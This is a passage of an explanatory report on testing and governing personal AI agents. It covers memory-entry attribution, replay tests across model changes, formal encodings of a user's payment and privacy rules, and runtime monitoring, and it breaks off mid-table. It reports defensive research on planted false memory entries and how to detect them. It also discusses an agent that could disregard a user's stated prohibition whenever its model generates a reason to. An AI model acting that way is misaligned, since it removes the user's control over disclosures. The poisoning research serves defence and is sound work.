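| Leave-one-out scores of M1, M2, M3 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Shapley values of M1, M2, M3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| v after deleting M1 | 1 | 0 |
| v after deleting M1 and M2 | 0 | 0 |

If Nadia is thinking of deleting both notes, she should test the agent without both. It makes sense to start with this test, because if removing everything about the allergy has no effect, she can skip the individual tests.

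An entry's effect depends on the request, so even a perfect score for this dinner wouldn't show which entries to delete. M3 doesn't affect the choice of food but determines when the agent books the table. Behnam and Wang found the same problem on a larger scale. Their estimates separated needed from unneeded entries fairly well for the question where they had measured the effect (0.78 on the scale above). But when they combined an entry's effects over past questions to predict its contribution to new ones, the correlation never exceeded 0.10. Of 109 needed entries in one of their tests, 77 mattered to only one question in thirty. They therefore make no claim about which entries an agent should keep.

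Nadia may also want to delete notes for reasons that effect scores don't measure. If Omar wants his diagnosis removed, she should delete both notes and anything derived from them, even if they have never influenced a booking.

### How many runs it takes

The example assumed that v is always 0 or always 1 for a given set of entries, but a language model can respond differently to the same input. Fixing the random seed doesn't reliably prevent this. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) describes a failed run that was repeated with the same model, settings and seeds. The new run differed from the completed part of the original.

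Suppose the agent avoids seafood in 80 per cent of runs with the allergy notes and 60 per cent without them. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed in each condition is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With rates of 0.8 and 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 78, so Nadia's agent would need about 80 runs with the notes and 80 without. To distinguish 0.8 from 0.7, it would need about 290 of each. Large effects take far fewer runs to detect. If the agent always avoids seafood with the notes and never does without them, a handful of runs will show it.

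The number of combinations is a bigger problem. Each entry can be present or absent, so n entries have 2ⁿ subsets. Nadia's three entries have eight subsets, so testing each subset 80 times takes 640 runs. Twenty entries have over a million subsets.

Sampling keeps this manageable. The tester draws some random orders, adds the entries one by one in each, and averages the changes. Sixteen orders of twenty entries involve at most 306 different subsets. The result is correct on average, but the error shrinks slowly. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove that with L orders of K entries, and v between 0 and 1, the chance that any estimate is wrong by ε or more is at most

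2K × exp(−Lε² / 2)

Guaranteeing errors below 0.05 for seven entries with 95 per cent probability requires about 4,500 sampled orders. This is a worst-case bound, and far fewer are often enough. It covers only the error from sampling the orders, and variation between runs of the model adds to that error. With seven entries, trying all 128 subsets would be easier.

### Finding the entries that spoil an answer

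Most of this work targets stored entries that make an agent answer wrongly. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) describes an early method that tests entries one at a time. The agent answers a question with no memory, with a single entry, and with an altered version of that entry. The method keeps the entry if it improves the answer and does at least as well as the altered version. On 87 questions based on LoCoMo, the agent scored 0.846 with this method, barely above the 0.839 with an ordinary search by meaning. But the method let in none of the 54 planted false entries, while the ordinary search let in 53.

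That zero is less impressive than it looks because the method could use the benchmark's own labels for harmful entries during selection. Srivastava acknowledges that a real agent would have to predict those labels. Testing an entry on its own also has the opposite weakness to leave-one-out. It would give M1 and M2 full credit in the original example, but no credit if the agent needed both.

MeClear looks at combinations. It works on one question at a time:

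1. The retriever fetches entries for the question, and MeClear freezes that list.
2. MeClear computes a leave-one-out score for each entry as a first screen.
3. It estimates Shapley values from 16 random orders and treats every entry below −0.05 as a suspect.
4. It removes the worst suspect, then the worst two, and so on, running the agent again each time.
5. It adopts the removal that improves the score most, and the smallest one if several tie, provided the agent now answers correctly. Otherwise it leaves the list alone.

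The store itself keeps every entry, which is sensible because an entry can spoil one answer and be essential to another. Yang and colleagues prove the counterpart of Nadia's example for harmful entries. If either of two false entries alone lowers the score by Δ, and both together lower it no further, each has a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of −Δ/2. With r such copies, each has a Shapley value of −Δ/r. The fixed cut-off of −0.05 could therefore miss every copy of an error that appears in twenty entries.

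Yang and colleagues took 368 questions that the agent could answer correctly about the ten LoCoMo conversations, and planted false entries among the five it retrieved. The table shows how often the agent answered correctly again after each method removed the entries it had flagged as suspect.

| What they planted | Cases | Leave-one-out | MeClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false entry | 375 | 87.2% | 89.6% |
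| Two entries, each harmful alone | 285 | 6.3% | 68.4% |
| Two entries, harmful only together | 85 | about 92%, by subtraction | 91.8% |
| All cases | 745 | 56.8% | 82.3% |

Nearly all of MeClear's advantage comes from the redundant pairs. Yang and colleagues kept a pair only if each entry alone was enough to make the agent fail, so leave-one-out was almost bound to do badly. They don't measure how often such pairs occur naturally, but the pairs are probably common in personal agents, since any system that keeps both notes and summaries will tend to store the same fact twice, as Nadia's does.

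The results support testing combinations more than they support MeClear in particular. Two existing methods that also sample combinations, ContextCite and ProxySPEX, restored the right answer in 81.5 and 77.3 per cent of cases respectively. The difference between MeClear and ContextCite could be due to chance. ProxySPEX removed exactly the planted entries in 54.2 per cent of cases, compared with 47.0 per cent for MeClear.

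Scores based on sixteen orders are also still quite noisy. In one case, two paraphrases of the same wrong date received scores of −0.094 and −0.219. The wording may explain some of the gap, but sampling error could easily produce it.

Srivastava's method and MeClear both need a way to judge whether an answer is correct, which an agent in use rarely has. To find out what a change would do, Nadia only has to see whether the agent chooses differently.

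### Replacing the language model

A vendor has good reasons to change the model behind an agent. When Zhu and Wu ran their memory system with eight different language models, the cost per question varied about thirtyfold, while accuracy changed little. The user's notes stay in place during such a change, but the agent's behaviour may still change.

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave three open models the same description of the agent's character, the same three memories of resisting pressure, and the same rules. The agent faced scenarios from 12 regulated fields where it had to choose between following a rule and giving way, for instance because a manager insisted. They also ran every model a second time with nothing changed, to see how much the results varied by chance. In all, they made 5,760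 runs.

Gemma kept to the rules in 97.1 per cent of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5 and GLM in 93.8. Rerunning the same model changed its rate by at most 0.8 points. The 3.3-point difference between Gemma and GLM is therefore real, while switching between DeepSeek and GLM made no detectable difference. The 2.5-point difference between Gemma and DeepSeek is less certain, because its confidence interval starts at 0.1 and Kang and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

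The character description and the memories raised Gemma's rate by 5.8 points but had no clear effect on the other two models. The results of testing M1 under one model may therefore not hold under the next. Asking the new model whether it will comply does not help either, because all three models' answers before the scenarios indicated strong compliance in every run. Adding an instruction that told the agent its infrastructure had changed and it should keep to its established principles also had no clear effect.

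The memories in this experiment were generic and fixed. Switching models might have a larger or smaller effect on an agent that has built up its memory with one model over several years.

Similar averages can hide changes in individual decisions, because a new model may fix some mistakes and introduce others. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studies models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search, and counts regressions, the judgements that an older version got right and a newer one gets wrong. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the regression rate was only 2.3 per cent with one set of instructions. Instructions that led the model through several rigid steps produced much higher rates for nearly all the model families. Going back to the old version can cause more regressions than the upgrade did.

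### Replacing the retriever or the summariser

Testing a new retriever takes comparatively little computation, because the tester can run the old and new retrievers on past requests and compare the lists of entries they fetch without calling the language model. Only the requests with different lists need full runs. For Nadia, the important cases would be those where the old retriever found M1 or M2 and the new one finds neither.

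A new summariser is harder to test because its effects are delayed. On the day of the change, M2 is still the summary that the old summariser wrote, so replaying the decision about Friday's dinner will show no difference. The tester must run the new summariser on the original chats and then replay later decisions with the new summaries. This is possible only if the agent kept the chats.

In the meantime, the agent has to work with summaries that another model wrote. Goyal and Ray (2026) measured the effect of this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*. Alibaba's Qwen was 13.3 points less accurate when it read free-form notes by Meta's Llama instead of its own. When both models filled in a form with fixed fields and relations, it made almost no difference which of them had written the memory. Goyal and Ray designed the form around the test data, so real conversations would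 fit it less neatly. Still, fixed fields look like a good choice for facts that must remain usable after a change of model, such as an allergy.

### Replaying past decisions before an update

A vendor can combine these tests into a suite of recorded decisions and replay it before every update. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" replay in which a new model receives the tool results from an old case and reasons about them. The software checks whether the new model makes the same observations and reaches the same verdict. Over a batch of 50 cases, this gives a rate of agreement between the old and new models. The replay calls no live services, so it does not repeat actions such as bookings.

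*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns industrial control, recommends similar practices. The operator fixes the model version, logs it with every decision, and replays recorded faults after each update. A separate validator decides whether the new behaviour is acceptable, regardless of how closely the new text matches the old. This suits personal agents too, because two nearly identical messages to a restaurant may differ only in whether they mention Omar's allergy.

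Nadia's own test suite might include dinners with and without Omar, a payment just above 100 euros, and a few requests for information about her friends. The vendor's general tests can't replace it, since they don't contain her notes. She would also have to keep the suite up to date, because a new model that repeats an old choice is wrong if she has since changed her mind. A full comparison requires fresh runs of the old model, which the vendor may already have withdrawn.

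### Modules that affect one another

If an update changes the model and the retriever together, testing each separately may miss how they interact. For example, *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five additions to a small language model: tools, memory, structured reasoning, reflection and planning. On 100 school mathematics problems, the model solved 43 per cent with tools, reasoning and reflection, 42 per cent when memory was added, and only 24 per cent when planning was added as well.

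Leave-one-out and Shapley values measure different things here too. Removing planning from the complete agent would raise its score by 18 points, while the Shapley value of planning is −5.7 points, because planning does less harm in many of the other combinations of modules. A vendor deciding whether to remove planning from the complete agent needs the leave-one-out result. The Shapley value is more useful to a developer who doesn't yet know which other modules the agent will have.

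These results come from one small model and few questions, and larger models may handle the extra parts better. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) gives some independent support for using Shapley values on modules. On algebra problems, the Shapley values for planning, reasoning and action correlated with another model's ratings of the same abilities at 0.81, 0.77 and 0.67.

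### What a replay leaves out

A replay can't reproduce what people would have done. If the agent had proposed an oyster bar on Friday, Nadia might have objected, and Omar would have eaten safely elsewhere. The test would still record a seafood booking. A tester could have a language model play Nadia's part, but the result would depend on how well the model imitates her.

Simulated services have a similar limit. Without the allergy notes, the agent might search for different restaurants, but the record contains results only for the search it made. Chronicle returns the saved outputs in order and stops if the number of calls changes, so a new search could receive the old results without warning. Running the search live avoids this, but the restaurants may have changed their menus or filled their tables since then.

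Removing M1 today also doesn't show what would have happened if Nadia had never saved it. The agent may have inferred from months of seafood-free dinners that she dislikes fish, and that inference would still be in the store during the test. To find that out, the tester would have to rebuild the memory without M1 from the day she saved it and replay everything since. With each further decision, the replay would depend more on guesses about how people would have responded.

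Finally, a test covers only the cases tried. Even if none of 50 randomly chosen past decisions changes under a new model, the model could still change almost 6 per cent of such decisions, at 95 per cent confidence. Testing on past decisions also misses situations that are new to Nadia, such as the first dinner to which Omar brings a child with a nut allergy.

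## What counts as a norm the user has stated

To check that the agent behaves as Nadia told it to, somebody has to decide which of her remarks were rules and what exactly they require. A replay isn't enough, because it only shows whether the agent still behaves as it did before, and her past bookings aren't rules.

### Obligation, prohibition and permission

A norm can be an obligation (something the agent must do), a prohibition (something it must not do) or a permission (something it may do). N2 prohibits the agent from ever passing on anyone's health information. N1 prohibits payments above 100 euros unless the agent has asked Nadia first.

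A rule counts as a norm only if the agent is able to break it. If Nadia's bank blocks every payment above 100 euros, the agent cannot exceed that limit, so the limit is a technical constraint and not a norm. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard for machine-readable rules, does not make this distinction clearly. The *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) defines a prohibition as "the inability to exercise an Action over an Asset", yet it also provides remedies for when somebody performs the prohibited act anyway.

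"Permitted" is ambiguous too. It can mean that Nadia has allowed something or only that she hasn't forbidden it. She has neither forbidden the agent to write to restaurants nor said that it may. If the agent treats everything she hasn't forbidden as permitted, it gains new powers whenever the vendor adds a tool.

### Goals, instructions, preferences and values

Several other things guide an agent in much the same way as a stated norm, which the user has expressly given it.

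| Kind | Example | How it differs from a stated norm |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Have a pleasant dinner with Omar | The agent can fall short of it without breaking a rule. |
| One-off instruction | "Book for 19:45 this Friday" | It binds the agent, but only for this task. |
| Inferred preference | Nadia likes quiet restaurants | The agent worked it out from her choices. |
| Value | Omar's privacy matters | It gives a reason for rules but doesn't pick out an act. |
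| Provider's or legal rule | The agent may not type in passwords | Nadia didn't lay it down and can't lift it. |
| Stated norm | N1 and N2 | Nadia laid it down, and it holds until she changes it. |

It can be hard to tell whether a remark states a norm or a preference. Suppose Nadia says, "I prefer to be asked first." She uses the word "prefer", but if she says it just after the agent has bought concert tickets unasked, she is probably giving an order politely. Her remark states a norm if she would regard a purchase without asking as a breach, rather than only as a less welcome way of doing things. *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a user turns down a run because it is raining. The agent may have failed to notice the rain, or the user may want to avoid running in the rain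 where possible, or never want to run in it at all. Only the last of these is a prohibition. Nadia's agent could ask her which purchases she means. Until she answers, it should treat the remark as binding, because an unnecessary question does less harm than an unwanted purchase.

Suppose the agent has inferred that Nadia never wants dinner after nine, and she hasn't contradicted this in a year. Her silence is poor evidence of agreement. She may never have seen the rule, and if the agent only offers earlier tables, she has had no reason to object. The rule becomes a stated norm if the agent shows it to her and she confirms it. Until then, the agent can use it to rank restaurants but shouldn't tell her that she made it.

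An inferred permission is riskier than an inferred restriction. The unconfirmed rule about late dinners means Nadia misses a few good tables, whereas an unconfirmed permission to skip the payment check could cost her money. Van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser (2015), in *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners*, suggest a similar division, in which an agent might learn norms that make it easier to use, while people might have to specify those that affect safety.

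Agents' memories don't reliably separate these categories. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong et al., 2026) presents a benchmark with six types of memory entry. One type holds the user's attributes, preferences and constraints, another holds the agent's role and the boundaries on its behaviour, and a third holds decision rules the agent has learned from interaction and feedback. N1 could plausibly go into any of these three, and none of them is reserved for rules the user has expressly stated.

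The agent may also fail to store a rule. In a test of 20 language models on extracting entries from conversations, the 16 open-weight models captured an average of 15 per cent of the entries that annotators had marked, and the four proprietary models captured 18 per cent. These averages cover every type of entry, so the rate for explicit rules may be higher. Even so, keeping a separate list of rules, in Nadia's own words and with the date of each, would be safer than relying on a model to select N1 for storage.

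### The parts of a norm

Even an explicit rule may be too vague to check. A working group at the 2025 seminar documented by Domingue and colleagues distinguishes activation (finding the rules that apply in a situation) from evaluation (deciding whether the situation breaks them). In the group's example, somebody must be in the library on Tuesdays between nine and six. The rule is inactive on Wednesday, but at ten on Tuesday it is active, and a person in the kitchen is breaking it.

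To answer both questions, a checker needs six facts about the rule: whom it binds, what act it covers, under what condition it applies, when it expires, what exceptions it has, and what priority it has over other rules. Here are Nadia's two rules, split into these parts.

| Part | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Nadia's agent | Nadia's agent |
| What act | Paying with her money | Passing on health information |
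| Condition | The payment exceeds 100 euros | None, so always |
| Until when | Until Nadia withdraws the rule | Until Nadia withdraws the rule |
| Exceptions | Nadia has approved the payment | None stated |
| Priority | None stated | None stated |

Filling in the table already required some interpretation. Nadia said "without asking me", so an agent could follow her words by asking and then paying before she replied. She surely meant that it should wait for her approval. It is less clear what counts as one payment. A restaurant might take a deposit of 60 euros now and another 60 on the night, and a subscription at 15 euros a month costs 180 a year. One careful version of N1 in ordinary language is: "Before you make any single payment of more than 100 euros with my money, get my approval for that payment." This version allows the two restaurant payments, so Nadia needs a different rule if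 she doesn't want that.

### N1 as an ODRL policy

An ODRL policy is a group of rules. Each rule is a permission, a prohibition or a duty, and it can name the party that issues it (the assigner), the party that receives it (the assignee), an action, and a target on which the assignee acts. W3C gives the example of a permission to play a music track on the condition that the listener first pays five euros. N1 can take the same form, with Nadia's consent in place of the five euros:

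```
{
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "uid": "N1",
  "profile": "personal-agent-terms",
  "permission": [{
    "assigner": "Nadia",
    "assignee": "her-agent",
    "target": "Nadias-card",
    "action": [{
      "rdf:value": { "@id": "ex:pay" },
      "refinement": [{
        "leftOperand": "payAmount",
        "operator": "gt",
        "rightOperand": { "@value": "100.00",
                          "@type": "xsd:decimal" },
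        "unit": "euro"
      }]
    }],
    "duty": [{
      "action": "obtainConsent",
      "consentingParty": "Nadia",
      "consentedParty": "her-agent",
      "constraint": [{
        "leftOperand": "event",
        "operator": "lt",
        "rightOperand": { "@id": "odrl:policyUsage" }
      }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

Short names replace the web identifiers that a working policy would use. The refinement limits the action to payments greater than ("gt") 100 euros. The duty requires the agent to obtain consent, and its constraint requires this to happen before ("lt", less than) the agent uses the permission. The two consent roles are existing ODRL terms, and the programming library RDFLib includes them. The action "pay" must come from a profile, ODRL's name for an added vocabulary, because it is not an existing ODRL term. Nadia's card is listed as the target because every ODRL permission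 must have one.

This policy allows large payments that meet a condition, but it doesn't forbid large payments that fail it. The "never" in N1 depends on an assumption outside the policy, that the agent may do only what a rule permits. If the software instead allows anything that no rule forbids, an agent that pays 150 euros unasked doesn't violate this policy. Like Nadia's own sentence, the policy also leaves open whether the agent may pay 80 euros.

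### What a formal policy gains and loses

With N1 in this form, a program can compare the amount with 100 and look for a recorded approval, without using a language model to interpret the rule. The comparison stays the same when the vendor replaces the model. Programs can also compare two policies. *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) defines a way to detect whether one policy is equivalent to, more restrictive than, or more permissive than another. When Nadia rewords a rule, her agent could use such a method to warn her if the new version permits something the old one did not.

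N2 gains much less from being formalized, because "health information" is hard to define. For example, it is unclear whether "no shellfish for one guest, please" counts. The seminar's working group separates regulative rules, which permit or forbid, from constitutive rules, which define what counts as what, such as when a travel expense is excessive. A formal N2 would need both kinds of rules, and something, probably a language model, would still have to judge whether a particular message fits the definition.

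Translation can also introduce errors. If a language model turns Nadia's sentence into a policy and writes "lt" for "gt", the agent will enforce the wrong rule every time. She is unlikely to spot this in the code above. The agent should keep her original sentence beside the policy and tell her in plain words what it would do in a few cases, such as bills for 99, 100 and 101 euros.

A more basic criticism is that some policy languages lack a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of which situations comply with each policy. Piero Bonatti, who also co-wrote the proposal for computer-using personal agents, raised this problem at the same seminar, warning that it affects some increasingly popular languages. He considered them ambiguous and under-specified, which matters when several parties must read a policy in the same way to avoid violations and sanctions. He didn't name ODRL, but later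 that year Salas and colleagues wrote that it still had no comprehensive formal semantics, and proposed one.

In the 2018 model, duties are rules, and one example policy contains only an obligation. But W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* defines a policy as a non-empty group of permissions or prohibitions, which would exclude that example. A more serious problem arises if N1's author adds an explicit prohibition on payments above 100 euros and gives permissions precedence. It is then unclear whether the permission overrides the prohibition immediately or only after the agent has obtained consent. Two programs might reasonably differ on this, and one of them would let the agent pay without asking.

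Researchers have been closing this gap. According to *Axis-Aligned Semantics for ODRL* (2026), Bonatti, Fornara and Harth have developed a trace-based semantics that covers permissions with duties, prohibitions with remedies, and obligations, and a W3C community group has published a draft specification. Some constraints remain ambiguous because these semantics give each quantity a single scale. A limit on an image's size, for instance, could apply to its width or its height.

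### Omar's allergy and the conflict with N2

The message to the restaurant breaks N2, a prohibition Nadia has stated, but without the warning the kitchen may serve Omar shellfish. She surely values protecting her guests, but she never gave the agent a rule about it, so this is not yet a conflict between two of her norms.

Before weighing one against the other, the agent should check whether it can respect both. It could choose a restaurant that serves no shellfish, or suggest that Omar call the kitchen himself. It could also request a meal without shellfish and give no reason, but the kitchen staff may assume he just dislikes it and take less care than they would over an allergy. If none of these options works, there are four common ways to resolve the conflict.

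| Method | What happens on Friday | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | If N2 comes first, the agent stays silent. If safety comes first, it tells the kitchen. | The same ranking applies to every case, however small the risk or large the disclosure. |
| Written exception | N2 gains the words "except allergies, to a kitchen that is cooking for that person". | It covers only what Nadia foresaw. |
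| Defeasible reasoning | N2 holds by default, and a more specific rule about allergies defeats it. | Somebody has to supply the specific rule and its rank. |
| Asking the user | The agent holds the table and asks Nadia before it sends the message. | She may be busy, asleep or tired of questions. |

Strict priority is the easiest to predict. ODRL offers a simple form of it, in which a policy can state that permissions override prohibitions or that prohibitions override permissions. The default is a third setting, "invalid", which voids the whole policy if any of its rules conflict. Suppose Nadia keeps all her rules in one policy and adds a permission to tell kitchens about allergies, which conflicts with N2. If nobody has chosen a setting, she also loses N1, though the conflict had nothing to do with money. None of the settings helps with the original dinner, for which she had stated only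 the prohibition.

A written exception is precise, and Nadia would probably want one for allergies and kitchens. But it wouldn't cover a different question that may come up next month, such as whether to tell an airline about a friend's wheelchair. The seminar's working group observed that organisations usually handle many exceptions to their expense rules by hand, and a private person is unlikely to foresee more than a company.

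Defeasible reasoning draws conclusions that later information can overturn. One well-known version, default logic, uses rules of this form:

if φ is true, and assuming ψ contradicts nothing else the agent holds, then conclude ψ

*Using Non-Monotonic Logics to Create a Dynamic Framework* (Wolff, 2023) gives the example of a user who normally swims on Wednesdays. On a Wednesday, the agent concludes that she will swim, but it withdraws that conclusion if it learns that the pool has closed.

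For the dinner, two default rules would be "if a message contains health information, don't send it" and "if a kitchen is cooking for somebody with an allergy, send the warning". Both apply on Friday, but the agent can't both send and withhold the same message. The logic yields two consistent sets of conclusions, called extensions, one with the message and one without. A cautious reasoner accepts only what holds in both extensions, so it concludes nothing about the message. To choose between them, the agent needs a ranking. If the ranking prefers the more specific rule, for instance, the agent warns the kitchen. If Omar's doctor rules out the allergy, the second rule no longer applies, and the agent withholds the message again without anybody rewriting N2.

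This handles change better than a fixed list of exceptions does, but it matters who supplied the second rule. The agent is following Nadia's rules if she supplied it, but if the language model generated it while writing the message, the agent can ignore N2 whenever the model can produce a good reason to.

The agent has time to ask Nadia here, which returns the decision to her. It should make the reservation first and ask before disclosing, because it can cancel the reservation but can't undo the disclosure. Her answer can then become a written exception, so she doesn't have to answer again before every dinner. If Omar were having an allergic reaction at the table, there would be no time to ask, and the agent would need a rule Nadia had agreed to in advance.

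### Norms from people around the user

Nadia wrote N2, although it protects Omar. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues argue that a personal assistant is also subject to norms from the people around its user, such as relatives and caregivers. Their example is an app that alerts a parent when a child leaves a permitted area. If the other parent comes home early and takes the child shopping, the alert causes needless alarm. Someone preparing a birthday surprise for the first parent may also not want the app to reveal where the child is.

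They blame such failures on designers who build a few fixed rules into the software. Their alternative, the socially adaptive electronic partner, stores norms explicitly, and other people with the appropriate rights can add to or change them. Before it accepts a norm, it checks whether it can comply without breaking those it already has. If it can't, it tells the person who requested the norm and looks for a solution with them. It treats norms as concrete expressions of values, so it can consider what a rule is for. On the shopping trip, the child is outside the area but safe with a trusted adult, so the alert may be unnecessary.

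Under this scheme, Omar could tell Nadia's agent that restaurants may know about his allergy but his colleagues may not. That would settle Friday's dilemma better than any guess about Nadia's wishes, since the information is about him. But somebody must decide which rights he gets. Nadia can refuse him if the decision is hers, but if everyone she meets can add rules, the agent may become useless to her, or strangers may use it to control her. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues acknowledge that letting people change rules while the system is running creates more opportunities for abuse.

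The paper also proposes that the agent be able to break a norm for the sake of a higher value, for example by releasing its user's medical data to a helper after an accident. Most people would probably agree with this in an emergency, but in everyday use it would make N2 hard to rely on, because Nadia couldn't know in advance when the agent would put a higher value first. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't test a system.

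### Finding out where user and agent disagree

If Nadia objects to the message, the agent needs to know what to change. It may have had a wrong fact, a missing rule or the wrong ranking. Alignment dialogues are conversations meant to find this out. The version by Wolff and colleagues is for agents that support healthy habits and that reason with default logic. Applied to the dinner, it would run like this:

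1. The agent states its action, its goal and the relevant circumstances. It wrote to the restaurant to keep Omar safe, because he is allergic and the kitchen serves shellfish.
2. Nadia picks out the part she disagrees with, here the decision to write.
3. The agent checks whether that part follows from facts it treats as certain. If so, it shows her the smallest set of facts that leads there, and she removes the wrong one.
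4. If the decision rested on an assumption, the agent asks what she would have wanted instead. She answers that it should have asked her first.
5. The agent looks for the reason it didn't do so. If it had considered asking but ranked it lower, it shows her the ranking to correct. If it had no rule that leads to asking, it requests one. If it had a rule that didn't apply, it shows her which condition was missing or which fact stood in the way.

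This procedure identifies what Nadia disagreed with, not just that she was unhappy. But Wolff and colleagues have not tried it with users, and they leave open how an agent should tell a permanent change from a one-off exception. "You should have asked me" might apply to Omar, to health information in general, or only to that Friday. The dialogue also requires an agent that reasons with explicit rules. A language model's explanation in step 1 might not reflect why it acted as it did, and Nadia would then correct a rule that had played no part.

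People may not enjoy such conversations either. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026) studied agents that ask users why they didn't follow health advice. In a focus group, questions about personal values often made people feel judged or guilty, and some found explicit mentions of values annoying or passive-aggressive. A larger experiment compared open and multiple-choice questions about users' reasons. Users felt that open questions let them answer more completely, but these took more effort and made the conversation less pleasant. For Nadia's agent, "May I tell the kitchen about Omar's allergy: this time, always, or never?" is probably a better question than one about how much she values privacy, and it also establishes how long her answer applies.

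### Conflicts without a single right answer

Asking helps only if the agent notices that something is unresolved. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, tested this with TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 cases about 40 invented people. In each case, the agent's memories conflict and the request omits what would settle the matter. There are three types of conflict:

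- in 193 cases, a preference depends on the context, and the request doesn't give the context;
- in 121 cases, the person's behaviour keeps changing without settling, such as a sleep schedule that they adopt, abandon and try again;
- in 227 cases, sources disagree, as when a written insurance policy requires one procedure and somebody has granted a spoken exception without clear authority.

Because the questions have no single correct answer, two other language models graded the responses. They gave up to four points each for noticing the conflict, explaining it, showing suitable confidence, asking for the missing information, and staying faithful to the memories. The test covered five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even when given every relevant memory, the best model scored below 15 out of 20. The models did best on preferences that depend on context, averaging almost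 15, and worst on unsettled behaviour, averaging between 10 and 11.

All five were weakest at asking for information they needed. In cases of unsettled behaviour, they averaged about 3.5 out of 4 for faithfulness but less than 0.7 for asking. They recounted the person's changes of mind accurately and then gave firm advice anyway. An agent that does this might mention both N2 and the allergy in its reasoning and still send the message.

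Fixed rules didn't resolve conflicts between remembered preferences. Choosing the preference supported by the most memories produced a tie in 28 per cent of the cases about context, and in 71.5 per cent the margin was at most one memory. Always using the newest memory or the highest-ranked source hid the disagreement. Always asking the user avoided a wrong commitment but didn't explain what was at stake. The grading favours responses that keep alternatives open, so fixed rules were bound to lose points. Yang and colleagues don't present the comparison as a general ranking.

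Their own method has the model decide what kind of response the evidence justifies before writing it. The model can commit to an answer, make the answer conditional, ask, verify, postpone, or suggest a trial that the user can reverse. Its instructions are to choose the least cautious option that the evidence supports, with more caution where a mistake would do more harm. The method helped Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched its confidence to the evidence better but covered less of what mattered, so its overall result hardly changed.

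TANGLE tests conflicting memories, not conflicts between a user's explicit rules, and models may give more weight to a flat "never" than to a pattern of behaviour. But a memory system can lose a rule before it reaches the model, just as it can lose a memory. When memory systems had to extract the entries from conversations themselves, Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7 per cent of cases, Mem0 in 69.1, A-mem in 47.0 and MemOS in 46.2. Otherwise, the model received only part of the conflict or none of it. If N2 is missing from the context window when Nadia's agent writes to the restaurant, the agent has no reason to ask her anything.

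## Checking conduct against the stated norms

Even if Nadia has settled the wording of N1 and N2, and the language model receives both rules whenever the agent acts, the agent can still break them. Someone can check for this by proving properties of the agent before she starts using it, monitoring it while it works, reviewing a sample of its actions afterwards, or testing it on invented cases.

| Method | What it examines | What it can establish for an agent built on a language model |
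|---|---|---|
| Model checking, before use | Every run that a mathematical model of the system allows | That the software around the language model blocks a forbidden action, whatever the model writes |
| Runtime monitoring, during use | The run in progress | Whether the agent has broken the rule so far |
| Audit, afterwards | A sample of logged actions | An upper limit on how often breaches occur |
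| Tests on invented cases | Situations that a tester made up | How often the agent breaks the rule in those situations |

### Proof before the agent starts

Model checking can give the strongest result of the four because it covers runs that have not happened yet, but it needs an accurate description of the system. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, distinguishes white-box systems, whose description matches the implementation, from black-box systems, which people can only observe. A language model is a black box for this purpose because, although the vendor has its weights, nobody has a description of its behaviour that would let a checker go through every reply to every possible message.

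The software around the model can be simple enough to check. Suppose a small program, the gate, holds Nadia's card details and makes every payment. A payment over 100 euros can be in four states:

1. not approved and not paid;
2. approved and not paid;
3. approved and paid;
4. not approved and paid.

Every payment starts in state 1. Nadia's approval moves it to state 2. The gate pays only from state 2, and paying moves the payment to state 3. No step leads to state 4, so the gate can't break N1. The check allows for the language model requesting any payment at any moment, so the proof still holds after the vendor installs a new model.

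The proof holds only if the gate program matches its description, approvals come from Nadia, and the gate is the only way to pay. If a shop has saved her card, the agent could buy something there without using the gate. The proof also doesn't cover anything the gate doesn't control, such as what the agent writes to a restaurant.

### Running a monitor on N1

Temporal logic adds expressions for time to ordinary logic. G means "always from now on", F means "at some point from now on", and O means "at some point up to now". In this notation, N1 is

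for every payment p: G [ (pay(p) and amount(p) > 100) → O approve(p) ]

The rule requires Nadia to approve every payment over 100 euros before it is made. A monitor reads the trace event by event and keeps a list of the payments she has approved.

The trace ends at the present, but the rule also covers the future, so checking it requires a third verdict besides "kept" and "broken". *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) uses three verdicts: *violated* if no continuation of the trace could satisfy the rule, *satisfied* if every continuation would, and *undecided* otherwise. The table below applies them to five events. One column covers only payment P2, which Nadia's agent must not make until she approves it.

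| Event | Approvals on the list | Rule for P2 alone | N1 as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent pays P1, a 60-euro restaurant deposit | none | undecided | undecided |
| 2. The agent asks Nadia to approve P2, concert tickets for 150 euros | none | undecided | undecided |
| 3. Nadia approves P2 | P2 | satisfied | undecided |
| 4. The agent pays P2 | P2 | satisfied | undecided |
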